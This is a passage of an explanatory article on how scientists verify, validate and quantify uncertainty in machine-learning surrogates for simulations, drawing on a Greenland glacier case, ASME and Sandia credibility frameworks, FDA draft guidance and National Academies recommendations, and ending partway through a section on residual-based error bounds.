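# Validating machine learning surrogates in AI-accelerated science

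## Surrogates, and what verification, validation and uncertainty quantification mean

In computational science, a surrogate is a fast approximate model that researchers train to stand in for a slow simulation or an experiment. The idea is older than deep learning, and Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, trace it to Box and Wilson's work on response surfaces, simple formulas that relate a system's settings to its output. Machine learning has since spread the practice across the sciences. *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (2026) lists learned weather models, models trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the properties of materials, and models of individual patients' hearts fitted to mechanical simulations.

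Surrogates are fast, but it is hard to know when to rely on a prediction that nobody has checked against the slow calculation. Engineers and national laboratories faced a similar problem with ordinary simulations decades ago, and they developed practices for it called verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Their goal is credibility, which is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a model for a stated use.

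### Why one simulation is not enough

Friction between Humboldt Glacier, in northern Greenland, and the bed it slides over helps determine how fast the glacier loses ice. Researchers can't measure this friction directly, so they infer it from the speed of the ice at the surface, which leaves many friction patterns plausible. In *An evaluation of multi-fidelity methods for quantifying uncertainty*, Jakeman, Perego and colleagues (2025) studied how this uncertainty affects projections of the glacier's change in mass between 2007 and 2100. They described the friction with 11,536 numbers, one for each point of a mesh covering the glacier.

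The standard approach, Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw a plausible friction pattern at random, run the simulation, record the change in mass and repeat. The squared error of the resulting average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so halving the error bar takes four times as many runs. One run of the team's best model took 4.18 hours. Reaching the team's final precision with that model alone would have taken about 4,600 runs, or 805 days on one processor. The team reached it in 36 days by combining a few dozen of those runs with more than ten thousand runs of coarser models, most of them with simpler physics.

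Design optimisation, control and inverse problems (working back from observed effects to their causes) take many simulation runs, as uncertainty analysis does. An engineer optimising a design, for example, needs a new simulation for each trial shape. Giacomini and Díez call all of these tasks "many-query" settings.

A surrogate requires most of its computation before it makes any predictions. Propp, Perego and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Decomposed Graph Neural Network Surrogate Modeling for Ice Sheets*, trained one for Humboldt Glacier in roughly 30 hours. It then takes about 15 milliseconds to predict the ice velocity across the whole glacier at one moment. A projection to 2100 needs many such predictions in succession, and the team had to run the slow model first to get training data. Even so, once the surrogate is trained, each additional friction pattern takes little computation.

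### How researchers build a surrogate

A simulation turns a list of inputs *μ* into an output *x*(*μ*), and a surrogate is a faster function *S* chosen so that *S*(*μ*) ≈ *x*(*μ*). The reference simulation is the slower, more trusted computation that *S* imitates.

An earlier surrogate for the same glacier shows the steps. In *A Hybrid Deep Neural Operator/Finite Element Method for Ice-Sheet Modeling*, He, Perego and colleagues (2023) drew 300 friction patterns from a probability distribution and ran a 100-year reference simulation for each, storing the ice thickness and velocity throughout. They used 280 of the patterns to train a neural network to predict velocity from friction and thickness, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared difference from the simulated velocities. Then they tested it on the other 20, which were not used in training. The squared error was about 0.2 percent of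 the squared velocity, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 5 percent in the velocity itself.

The network replaced only the most computationally demanding part of the simulation. A conventional solver still calculated how the ice changed over time, using the network's velocity at each step. This reference simulation was light, taking about two minutes a run, and the hybrid version took 24 seconds.

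The surrogate's training regime is the set of conditions that its training data cover. Here it included friction patterns from one distribution, a single low-emissions climate scenario and a span of one hundred years.

Researchers choose among several kinds of surrogate:

- A Gaussian process treats the output at each input as a normally distributed random variable, correlated with the outputs at nearby inputs. It gives an error estimate with every prediction and suits problems with few inputs and little data.
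- A neural network is a flexible function with many adjustable weights. It copes with large numbers of inputs but needs a lot of training data.
- A neural operator is a network that maps one whole field to another, such as friction across a glacier to velocity across the glacier. The network of He and colleagues is of this kind.
- A physics-informed neural network has the governing equations built into its training objective, so that training penalises predictions that violate them. Some versions need no simulation data at all.

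Some learned models are trained without a simulator. Giacomini and Díez's definition also covers a function fitted to forces measured in an experiment when no equations are known. Learned weather models are a mixed case because much of their training data is reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that forecasting centres produce by combining historical observations with a physical forecast model.

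How a surrogate can be checked depends on where its training data came from. Anyone with a reference simulation can run it at almost any new input, including one far from the training data, and compare the results. Developers of a weather model fitted to the historical record can only hold back part of the record or wait for new weather, so they can test the model only under conditions that happen to occur. However, their tests measure error against something close to the real atmosphere, whereas a test against a simulator measures agreement with another model.

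### Verification, validation, calibration and uncertainty quantification

Engineers have standardised much of this vocabulary, most recently in *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (American Society of Mechanical Engineers, 2022).

Verification is checking that the code does what it should and solves its equations correctly. A training course at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, *Introduction to Verification, Validation (V&V), Uncertainty Quantification (UQ), and Credibility Processes* (Eckert, 2020), divides it into code verification and solution verification. Code verification looks for bugs. Solution verification measures numerical error, which arises because a computer divides space and time into finite pieces. Analysts usually estimate this error by making the pieces smaller and seeing how much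 the result changes.

Validation is checking against observations that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. An old mnemonic, repeated in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), is that verification means building the model right and validation means building the right model. Under the definition in the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), the real value of the quantity of interest should lie within some tolerance of the model's prediction. The intended use determines the tolerance, so a model can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. The quantity of interest is the output on which a decision or claim depends. For Humboldt Glacier it is usually the change in ice mass, because that affects sea level. An acceptance criterion is a threshold, fixed before testing, that a prediction must meet. *Verification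 and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025), whose sixteen recommendations adapt engineering practice to learned models, gives the example of a sea-level projection precise to 1 percent of its mean, and notes that aerospace design may require much greater precision.

Calibration is adjusting a model's uncertain inputs until its output matches observations of the particular system under study. It is easily confused with training. Training a glacier surrogate sets the network's weights so that it reproduces the simulator. Calibration then keeps those weights fixed and searches for the friction pattern that gives the closest match to the measured surface speed. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues recommend Bayesian calibration, which yields a probability distribution over friction patterns instead of a single best one. They also insist that validation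 use data not used in training or calibration.

Machine learning uses the word "validation" differently from engineering, which causes confusion. A developer typically splits a dataset at random, trains on most of it and scores the model on the rest. This is a good way to detect overfitting, where a model reproduces its training examples but does badly on new ones. It estimates accuracy only on cases like the training data. The 20 friction patterns that He and colleagues held out came from the same distribution as the other 280, and the same simulator supplied the correct answers. The test used no measurements of the glacier's later behaviour. In engineering terms this is part of solution verification, and Jakeman, Barba and colleagues consider it insufficient even for that, since one score does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger network. When the held-out data are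 real observations, as in weather forecasting, the test is closer to validation in the engineer's sense, provided the test conditions resemble those of the intended use.

A surrogate with a good held-out score can still be wrong about the quantity of interest. Propp and colleagues' surrogate predicted velocities accurately over the whole glacier. The team then used it to estimate how much ice would cross the grounding line, where the glacier lifts off its bed and starts to float, under 180 different friction patterns. The average of these estimates was right, but their spread was too narrow, so anyone using the surrogate to estimate risk would have been overconfident. Further training on a small dataset, with each example drawn from a different friction pattern, largely fixed this. In a similar case, He and colleagues changed their training method and cut the held-out error by 40 percent,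 but the change also seemed to make the hybrid model slightly underestimate the loss of mass. They did not establish why.

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a prediction may be wrong and identifying the sources of error. Part of the uncertainty is usually aleatoric, meaning that it comes from irreducible variability in the system. The rest is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more data or a better model. For an ordinary simulation, the sources include inexact inputs and parameters, numerical error, and error in the equations. A surrogate adds sampling error, because its training set is finite, and optimisation error, because training a neural network from different random starting points generally produces different networks.

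So a single built-in estimate, such as a Gaussian process's error bar, usually covers only part of the total uncertainty. According to *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), an uncertainty estimate is itself a claim that needs testing in the scientific setting where people will use it, and quoting a variance is not enough.

### The two gaps

Write *y* for what actually happens in the world. The total error of a surrogate's prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

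*y* − *S*(*μ*) = [*x*(*μ*) − *S*(*μ*)] + [*y* − *x*(*μ*)]

The gap between the surrogate and the reference simulation is *x*(*μ*) − *S*(*μ*). Anyone with enough computing time can measure it at a chosen input by recomputation, which means obtaining the result again with the reference simulation or an independent method. The gap between the reference simulation and the world is *y* − *x*(*μ*), and measuring it requires observations. Wrong inputs, numerical error and model discrepancy all contribute to this second gap. Model discrepancy is the difference from reality that remains even when a model has its best parameter values.

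A simulator can differ from the real world much more than a surrogate differs from the simulator. State-of-the-art ice-sheet models give widely differing projections of ice loss, according to *Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification for Ice Sheet Simulations* (2024), and replacing one of them with a surrogate that needs less computation adds its own bias.

The Humboldt study by Jakeman, Perego and colleagues shows how an error bar can hide this. They estimated the average change in mass by 2100 as −639.06 gigatonnes, plus or minus 0.23. The 0.23 describes only how far the average might have moved had they drawn other friction patterns. The projections varied much more from one friction pattern to another, with a standard deviation of about 18 gigatonnes. Neither figure accounts for possible errors in the equations. The team left out the ocean's effect on the ice and used a low-emissions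 scenario, and they say these two choices explain why their projected loss is significantly smaller than in two other recent studies of the glacier. They are open about all this, since their purpose was to test a statistical method. A surrogate that matched their simulation perfectly would have reproduced the same omissions.

The gaps can be positive or negative, so they can also cancel. If a simulation overestimates ice loss and its surrogate predicts less loss than the simulation does, the surrogate may match observations better than the simulation, but only because the two errors offset each other. That agreement may vanish under other conditions, which is a reason to measure each gap separately where possible.

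### Four domains

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues distinguish four domains, or sets of conditions under which a model operates. They illustrate them with an example about Humboldt Glacier, loosely based on the work of He and colleagues. Each domain has its own boundary conditions and timescale, and often a different output to predict.

| Domain | What the glacier model must predict | Evidence to compare with |
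|---|---|---|
| Verification | The full state of the ice in simplified problems | Known or very accurate solutions, which analysts can generate as needed |
| Calibration | Surface velocity, treating the glacier as steady | Measurements of surface velocity |
| Validation | How fast the grounding line has moved in the past decade | A short observed record |
| Application | Change in mass by 2100 | None |

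The physical processes become more complicated and the data scarcer further down the table. The validation domain is the set of conditions under which people have compared predictions with observations, and the application domain is the set of conditions under which they will use the predictions. In this example, a model that reproduces a decade of grounding-line movement has passed a relevant test, but its projection for 2100 is of a different quantity, in a warmer climate, after ninety years of accumulated change.

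In a conventional simulation, the equations provide much of the justification for applying evidence from one domain to another. Conservation of mass will hold in 2100 as it does now, although empirical ingredients such as the friction law may hold less well. A surrogate fitted purely to data has no such guarantee, and its behavior outside its training regime depends on the type of function and the details of training. The hybrid design of He and colleagues is in between, because it keeps the equation that tracks ice thickness and takes only the velocity from the network. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues report progress in quantifying extrapolation error for hybrids that combine reliable equations with a less reliable component. They write that dependable methods for estimating the error in the structure of purely learned models still require significant research.

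### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation is prediction within the range of conditions the data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. In Eckert's course, analysts state whether the application domain lies entirely within the validation domain, overlaps it or falls completely outside it, and what evidence supports any extrapolation. For a surrogate, analysts need to repeat this exercise with the training regime in place of the validation domain. A prediction may well interpolate within the simulations but extrapolate beyond the observations. This is usually the case in climate work, where a simulator can supply training data for 2100 but there are no observations from that year.

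Interpolation and extrapolation are easy to tell apart with one or two inputs, because the data can be plotted, but harder to tell apart with many. Suppose the training data span, for each input separately, the range that contains 95 percent of the values that will occur in use. With 20 independent inputs, only 36 percent of new cases fall within range on every input, and with 100 inputs about 0.6 percent do. Almost every new case is then an extrapolation in some respect, though often a slight and harmless one. A new case can also lie within range on every input and still be a combination unlike anything in the training data. Covering all the combinations is impractical, because a grid with ten values for each of 20 inputs has 10²⁰ points. Jakeman, Perego and colleagues put the practical limit for the usual kinds of surrogates at somewhere between 10 and 20 inputs.

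Neural operators get past that limit in part because the inputs are not really independent. Friction at one point of a glacier resembles friction nearby. In tests by He and colleagues on a simplified, artificial ice sheet, the mean squared test error with 180 training patterns was about four times as large when friction varied over distances of 20 kilometres as when it varied over 80. Raising the number of patterns to 380 closed only a small part of the difference. The relevant number of inputs is therefore roughly the number of independent ways in which they can vary, which is seldom known in advance. Jakeman, Perego and colleagues reduced this number by compressing the friction on Humboldt Glacier to 10 numbers. The statistics then took far less computation but substantially understated the variance of the change in mass.

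It can even be unclear which variable defines the boundary. He and colleagues trained their network on simulated years 1 to 100 and then ran their hybrid model to year 150. Ice thickness stayed within 3 percent of the reference simulation for the first century, and the difference grew more or less steadily afterwards, in what they call the extrapolation region. But the network's inputs are friction and thickness, not the date, so year 130 is outside the training data only to the extent that the ice has by then taken on a shape absent from the training runs. Some of the growth in error may instead come from small errors accumulating from one time step to the next. Telling these explanations apart requires the reference simulation, which in this case was available and took two minutes to run.

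Data for checking a model's prediction are often unavailable. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues quote the engineer Schwer, who says that people develop models to make predictions "where no experimental data could, or would, be obtained". Similar reasoning applies to surrogates, which are built to avoid running a slow simulation. When no data exist and nobody will run the slow simulation, trust in a surrogate's prediction needs some basis other than a direct check.

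## What engineering standards and national laboratories require

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have had no direct way to check their most important predictions since September 1992, when the United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test. Until then, a designer could settle a dispute about a calculation by detonating a device underground. Afterwards, the laboratories had to judge whether ageing weapons would work using only simulations, smaller experiments and the records of old tests. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, paid for much larger supercomputers, and laboratory staff drew up procedures for deciding when to believe the simulations' results.

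Other engineers face a milder version of the problem, because crash tests and clinical trials are possible but expensive. Professional societies and regulators have written rules for these engineers. The rules are good evidence of what experienced people have learned to demand before relying on a computed prediction, but weaker evidence that a model that passes will be right, because they are based mostly on judgement and past cases.

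### The ASME standards

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) started its work on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) with a single guide for solid mechanics. By March 2026, its *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* contained eleven documents.

VVUQ 10, the successor to that first guide, covers solid mechanics, including questions such as whether a bracket will crack under load. It describes how to build the model, verify the code, estimate numerical error, design validation experiments and quantify uncertainty. In its hierarchical approach, engineers compare the model with tests of single components, then of assemblies, and then of the complete structure if they can afford it. One companion document works through a detailed example, and another covers how to explain uncertainty to the person making the decision.

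ASME's VVUQ 20 standard covers fluid flow and heat transfer. An engineer picks one variable, such as the temperature at a sensor, and one set of test conditions, called a validation point. The engineer then compares the difference between simulation and measurement with an uncertainty that combines numerical error, uncertain inputs and measurement error. Measurement error matters because nobody can show that a simulation is more accurate than the data used to test it. A 2024 supplement extends the comparison to several variables, places or times at once.

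### How much evidence a decision needs

VVUQ 10 and VVUQ 20 explain how to carry out the checks. VVUQ 40, which ASME wrote for medical devices, covers how much checking is enough. Under its rule, the rigour of the evidence should match how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

ASME's worked example is the tibial tray, the metal plate in an artificial knee that sits on top of the shinbone. Manufacturers make trays in several sizes and must show that they survive repeated loading. In the example, engineers use a simulation to find the size most likely to fail, then put that size through a physical fatigue test. If the simulation is wrong, the laboratory may test the wrong size, which would be a serious mistake but a smaller one than relying on the simulation instead of the test.

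The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed the scheme, with acknowledgement, for AI models that supply evidence on the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), proposes seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much weight the model's output has relative to other evidence ("model influence") and how serious the harm from a wrong decision could be ("decision consequence").

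The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a manufacturer uses a model to check from images that each vial contains the right volume of an injectable drug. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, which lowers the model's influence, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

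Sampling the vials lowers the risk because the decision no longer depends on the model alone, although the model itself is no more accurate. The FDA lists this among the remedies for a model that falls short. A company can bring in other kinds of evidence to rely less on the model, test the model more rigorously, give it more data, add controls or change the modelling approach. Decisions often depend heavily on surrogates, because people tend to build them for questions on which other evidence is scarce.

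The guidance is still a draft. In June 2026 FDA officials were working to finalise it after receiving more than 1,400 comments, according to *DIA*, a report by the professional society RAPS from the Drug Information Association's annual meeting. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page of the FDA's drug centre, also describes the document as a draft, and no final version appears to have been published since. The FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development in January. The FDA has had turnover in its leadership, but PharmaVoice reported in July 2026 that the agency's policies on drug companies' use of AI had not changed.

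Sandia follows a similar rule. Its Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which dates from 2007, is a table for rating the evidence behind a simulation. In a talk on the subject, the Sandia mathematician Erin Acquesta listed its six elements:

- Representation and geometric fidelity: how accurately the model depicts the physical object.
- Physics models: whether the model includes the physics that matters.
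- Code verification: whether the code has bugs.
- Solution verification: how large the numerical error is.
- Validation: how well the model agrees with experiments.
- Uncertainty quantification: how uncertain the result is, and how much of that uncertainty more knowledge could remove.

An assessor gives each element a level from 0 to 3. Assessors check whether the team has met the requirement but do not insist on a particular method. The level a project needs depends on the consequences of the decision and on how much the decision relies on the model rather than other information. Acquesta stressed that the entire process has to reach that level. A careful uncertainty estimate does not make up for unverified code, because an error bar will not reveal a bug or a wrong equation.

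*A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) proposes draft levels for how well a team can explain a machine learning model's behaviour. Its review requirements come largely from the original table.

| Level | Model's part in the decision | Consequence | Who reviews the work | Explanations of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
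| 0 | Minimal | Low | Nobody; the team's own judgement is enough | None |
| 1 | Some | Moderate | Colleagues, informally | Some |
| 2 | High | High | Independent reviewers from the same institution | Applied and assessed |
| 3 | The model decides | High | Independent reviewers from outside | Comprehensively applied and assessed |

At the highest level of this scheme, a laboratory that intends to act on a model's output alone in a matter of high consequence must involve outsiders in certifying the model.

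### Adapting the rules to learned models

The original elements fit neural networks poorly because a network often contains no description of an object's shape and no equations, which leaves an assessor little to rate under the first two headings. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021), a project for its nuclear deterrence programme, needed to judge a classifier's predictions from small, expensive sets of test data on weapon components, and used the maturity model as a guide.

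The resulting list, described in Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*, still has six elements. Data representation is now first, where the assessor asks whether the training, testing and validation data are representative. The next three are the physical phenomena the model must preserve, the quality of the software, and whether the model's users can get an explanation of its solutions. Validation and uncertainty quantification keep their places.

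Explainability is a poor substitute for solution verification because explaining a prediction doesn't measure its error. Acquesta's version of the list keeps both, with one element for evaluating the code and the solution and another for explainability. Goode and colleagues add that an explanation is an approximation of the model, and that researchers have so far put little effort into checking whether explanations are right.

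Solution verification is hard to keep because it depends on a known rate of convergence. Let *h* be the spacing of the mesh on which a conventional solver works. For a method of order *p*, the error *e*(*h*) is roughly proportional to *h*ᵖ once the mesh is fine enough. An analyst verifying the code picks a problem with a known answer, runs the code on two meshes, and calculates the order actually achieved:

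*p* = log[*e*(*h*) / *e*(*h*/2)] / log 2

With a second-order method, halving the mesh spacing should cut the error to a quarter. Suppose halving it twice reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.04 and then to 0.02. The error only halves each time, so the achieved order is 1 instead of 2, and the code probably has a bug even if all three answers look reasonable.

The same rate gives an error estimate when the true answer is unknown. If a second-order code gives 10.4 on the coarse mesh and 10.1 on the fine one, the remaining error on the fine mesh is about (10.4 − 10.1)/(2² − 1) = 0.1. The true solution of the equations is therefore near 10.0.

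Neither calculation works for a neural network, because there is generally no known rate at which its error should fall. More data, a larger network and longer training usually reduce the error, but theory seldom predicts by how much, and two training runs from different random starting points give different errors. With a conventional solver, the analyst would know what improvement to expect. If a developer doubles a network's training data and the error falls by only a tenth, the cause may be a bug, poor settings, an unlucky starting point or a function that is hard to learn.

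Developers can still test a training procedure on a problem they have constructed themselves. Acquesta described such a test for an epidemic model in which ordinary equations track susceptible, infected and recovered people and a small neural network supplies the rate of quarantine. The team chose the network's weights, generated artificial data from the resulting model, and found that training on part of the data could recover the correct parameter values, even when the data were limited. Training failed when the team supplied only the number of people who had recovered by the end of the epidemic, because many different histories lead to the same final number. A test like this can expose a faulty procedure or inadequate data, but it can't show that the real epidemic behaves like the artificial one.

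For Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, verifying a learned model means measuring how its error changes as the data and the network grow. Their sixteen recommendations begin with defining the problem. Developers should record their prior knowledge and the model's purpose, choose the quantities of interest, and describe each of the four domains separately. The next recommendations cover verification and validation, and the last group covers maintaining a model's credibility over time. They offer the recommendations as guidance for documenting a modelling process openly, and reject a rigid checklist. The guidance applies both to people who develop new algorithms and to people who use a model to support a scientific claim.

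ASME has no standard for machine learning. Its list of standards and committees, *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, includes VVUQ 70 only as the name of a subcommittee, and the March 2026 portfolio contains no document with that number. In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction*, Kirsch, Fathi and Rider (2024) wrote that best practices for judging the credibility of surrogates were not yet established.

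The subcommittee, chaired by Joshua Kaizer, is now working on a framework. Kaizer is an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who has reviewed more than 30 analyses supporting reactor safety simulations. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, he limits the proposal to models that predict physical values. The proposal starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and an assessor considers whether there is reasonable evidence for each.

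Kaizer gives two reasons for building it this way. First, most existing frameworks depend on experience and expert judgement, so they may miss a kind of error that nobody has met before. A checklist, like a surrogate, is based on past cases and may fail on a new one that differs from them. Second, engineers have fitted formulas to data for more than a century, and it is unclear why machine learning should need separate treatment. Kaizer therefore treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which people know more than the current data show. On this view, a conventional simulation deserves more trust only to the extent that someone can say what the extra knowledge is and why it applies. The proposal is a conference presentation, and the axioms will need testing on real models before anyone can tell how much they help.

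### Testing before and after deployment

A simulation code changes when its developers release a new version. A learned model can also change through retraining on new data, and its conditions of use can drift even when the model stays the same. Recent proposals for learned models therefore put more weight on what happens after initial testing.

The most demanding requirements concern foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to many tasks. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) advises the Department of Energy on using such models in areas including fusion, nuclear reactors and the electricity grid. It recommends that programmes declare acceptance criteria in advance, for a specific task and a specific range of operating conditions. For high-stakes uses, such as controlling a fusion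 experiment, it describes three stages of testing. The model runs first against a detailed simulator, then on the actual control hardware, and finally in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and staff record its outputs but nobody acts on them.

Shadow operation is valuable because it tests a model on conditions its developers did not select. Oddly, the committee required models to meet the criteria in the simulator and hardware stages before full deployment, but set no pass criterion for shadow operation.

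After deployment, any change to the data, the model, the controller or the permitted operating conditions would trigger mandatory requalification. The FDA's more lenient draft recommends monitoring a model's performance and repeating some of the credibility steps, depending on how large a change is and how it affects performance. The stricter rule suits a reactor or a grid, but anyone who improves a model every few weeks would spend much of their time requalifying it. The FDA's approach takes less work, but it relies on the developer to recognise which changes matter, and the effect of retraining a neural network is hard to predict.

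The National Academies committee also wanted a record of each model's data, random seeds, software and hardware, since the same training code can give different results on different machines. It proposed setting a limit in advance on how much results may vary between runs. As in VVUQ 40, requirements would be stricter for higher-stakes uses. For exploratory science, reproducible results and consistency with physical laws might be enough. A model that supports a regulatory decision would also need validated uncertainty estimates and full records of its origins, and one that controls equipment would need guaranteed response times and a safe fallback.

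The committee concluded that methods analogous to those for conventional simulations "do not exist for, or map directly onto, foundation models". It considered exploratory science, surrogate modelling and advisory uses appropriate now, but wanted control, protection and licensing to wait until the department has developed suitable standards. It also expected AI to increase the demand for physical experiments, because in high-stakes applications only experiments can show whether a prediction is right.

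The Department of Energy has since begun a much larger programme of this kind, the Genesis Mission, which a presidential order established in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade by connecting AI systems with supercomputers, laboratories and data. An April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, briefly describes how the department will evaluate the models. The department promises open tools and benchmarks to test each model's "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety", and describes a repository in which every model, agent and dataset has a documentation card. The fact sheet contains no acceptance criteria, risk levels or rules for retesting a model after a change.

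The mission's list of 26 scientific challenges is a little more specific. According to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), the department wants approval gates, audit logs and analysis that accounts for uncertainty for experiments in the nuclear weapons programme, and "verification and testing harnesses for AI outputs" for safety documents. Nuclear News quotes numerical targets only for speed and cost. AI should at least halve the time it takes to deliver nuclear power and cut operating costs by more than 50 percent. Given Sandia's experience, the department may well have stricter internal procedures, but what it has published for the mission falls well short of the National Academies' proposals.

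### Use outside the validated conditions

All of these documents have to deal somehow with predictions for conditions that nobody has tested.

| Document | Use outside the validated conditions |
|---|---|
| VVUQ 10 | Engineers justify a prediction for the whole structure partly by testing its components |
| VVUQ 20 | The method gives the accuracy at a validation point; accuracy anywhere else is a matter of engineering judgement |
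| VVUQ 40 | The analyst assesses whether the existing evidence is relevant to the intended use |
| Sandia's maturity model | Extrapolation is not one of the six elements; Sandia's training course has analysts describe it separately |
| Jakeman, Barba and colleagues | Developers specify the application domain separately; dependable error estimates for purely learned models need more research |
| National Academies | Users confine the model to conditions with sufficient evidence; unfamiliar inputs trigger a safe fallback |
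| FDA | The company explains why its test data apply to the intended use, and watches for drift |
| Genesis Mission fact sheet | The department will test generalisability; it sets no limits on use |

The older engineering standards leave much to judgement, which is reasonable when an engineer knows the physics and can argue, for instance, that a slightly higher load will not make a part fail in a new way. ASME formalised one argument of this kind in VVUQ 30.1, a 2024 standard on scaling analysis. Engineers cannot deliberately cause an accident in a full-size nuclear plant to test a simulation, so they build smaller test facilities and use scaling analysis to work out how behaviour there differs from behaviour in the plant. They write the governing equations in terms of ratios, such as the ratio of inertia to friction in a flow. If the important ratios match, the small facility is informative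 about the plant despite the difference in size.

Scaling analysis supports a kind of extrapolation, but it requires knowing the equations. A surrogate that takes raw temperatures and pipe diameters as inputs is not built to give related answers for systems with matching ratios. If its developers used the ratios as inputs instead, a large plant might fall within the training regime even when all the data came from small facilities. The ratios are an example of the extra knowledge that Kaizer has in mind.

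The National Academies committee preferred to restrict the use of a learned model that fails validation in some regime. Users keep it for the conditions where the evidence is sufficient, or move it to an advisory role or back into shadow mode until it qualifies again. It is hard to know where the evidence stops being sufficient. When a model has many inputs, a detector that flags every unfamiliar case may flag almost everything, and a more tolerant one may miss a case that matters.

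In its draft, the FDA asks companies to explain how they kept their test data independent of the data used in development, and suggests taking the test data from a different clinical trial, health care system or manufacturing batch. This is a harder test than the random split common in machine learning, because the test data differ from the training data in ways that the developer did not choose. However, a model that passes on data from a second hospital may still fail at a third. The FDA also avoids the word "validation" for the data that developers use to tune a model, which removes the confusion described in the previous section.

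A more fundamental objection is that validation is impossible for most of the systems people care about. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made this argument in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were concerned with models of groundwater and similar systems. Governments were using these models to decide, among other things, where to bury nuclear waste. They argued that verifying a statement means establishing its truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. Natural systems are open, meaning that modellers never know all the inputs and have to make assumptions about properties and processes they can't fully observe.

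Agreement with observations does not solve the problem, because an incorrect model might also match the data. For example, many friction patterns fit Humboldt Glacier's surface speeds. The three authors concluded that observations can confirm a model to some degree but never validate it, and that a model that matched the past may still fail later, when small errors have built up or the system itself has changed. They worried that officials and the public would take "validated" to mean "true". They thought models were most useful for exploring a system and challenging what people believe about it.

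Engineers usually reply that they mean something more modest by "validation". VVUQ 40, the FDA's draft and the National Research Council's definition all tie it to a stated use. The simulation of the knee implant can be wrong in some details as long as it identifies the weakest size, and physical tests of several sizes can show whether it does. The National Academies committee also wrote that validation is not a matter of passing or failing once and for all.

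The reply works for uses like that one, where people can test the model under conditions close to those in which they will rely on it. It is much weaker for a projection of ice loss in 2100, because extending a decade of evidence about the grounding line that far requires a further argument about which processes will stay the same, and the definition does not provide one. For predictions of this kind, the engineers' definition and the objection of Oreskes and colleagues lead to nearly the same conclusion.

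The objection is weaker for the other gap, between a surrogate and its reference simulation. A simulation is a closed system in the relevant sense, because its equations and inputs are fully specified. Matching it at a hundred tested inputs still does not prove that the surrogate will match it at the next one, but mathematics can sometimes help if something is known about how fast the simulation's output can change between inputs.

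## What can be proved about a prediction outside the training data

Suppose an engineer knows that the outputs of a simulation and its surrogate can each change by at most 2 per unit change in the input. If the two outputs differ by 0.1 at a tested input, then at an input 0.05 away they can differ by at most 0.1 + (2 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.3. This guarantee holds even outside the training regime. But it weakens quickly, to 4.1 at a distance of 1, and for most simulations nobody knows the maximum rate of change.

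Proving more about a prediction requires additional knowledge. If the governing equations are known, an analyst can check the prediction against them. If new cases resemble old ones, past errors indicate the size of future ones. If someone understands how a simulator goes wrong, they can account for that in the error bar.

### Error bounds from the governing equations

Many simulations come down to solving a linear system *Au* = *f*, in which the matrix *A* encodes the physics, *f* describes the loads or sources, and *u* is the unknown state. Suppose a surrogate's answer is *v*. Nobody knows *u*, but anyone can calculate the residual *r* = *f* − *Av*, the amount by which *v* fails to satisfy the equations. Since *f* = *Au*, the residual equals *A*(*u* − *v*), and so

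*u* − *v* = *A*⁻¹*r*, which gives ‖*u* − *v*‖ ≤ ‖*A*⁻¹‖ ‖*r*‖

Here ‖*r*‖ is the length of the vector *r*, and ‖*A*⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which *A*⁻¹ can stretch a vector. By similar reasoning, the error is at least ‖*r*‖/‖*A*‖.

Let *A* have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let *f* = (3, 3). The true solution is (1, 1). If a surrogate gives (1.1, 1.0), the residual is (−0.2, −0.1), with length 0.22. Since ‖*A*⁻¹‖ = 1 and ‖*A*‖ = 3, the error must lie between 0.07 and 0.22, and the actual error is 0.10.

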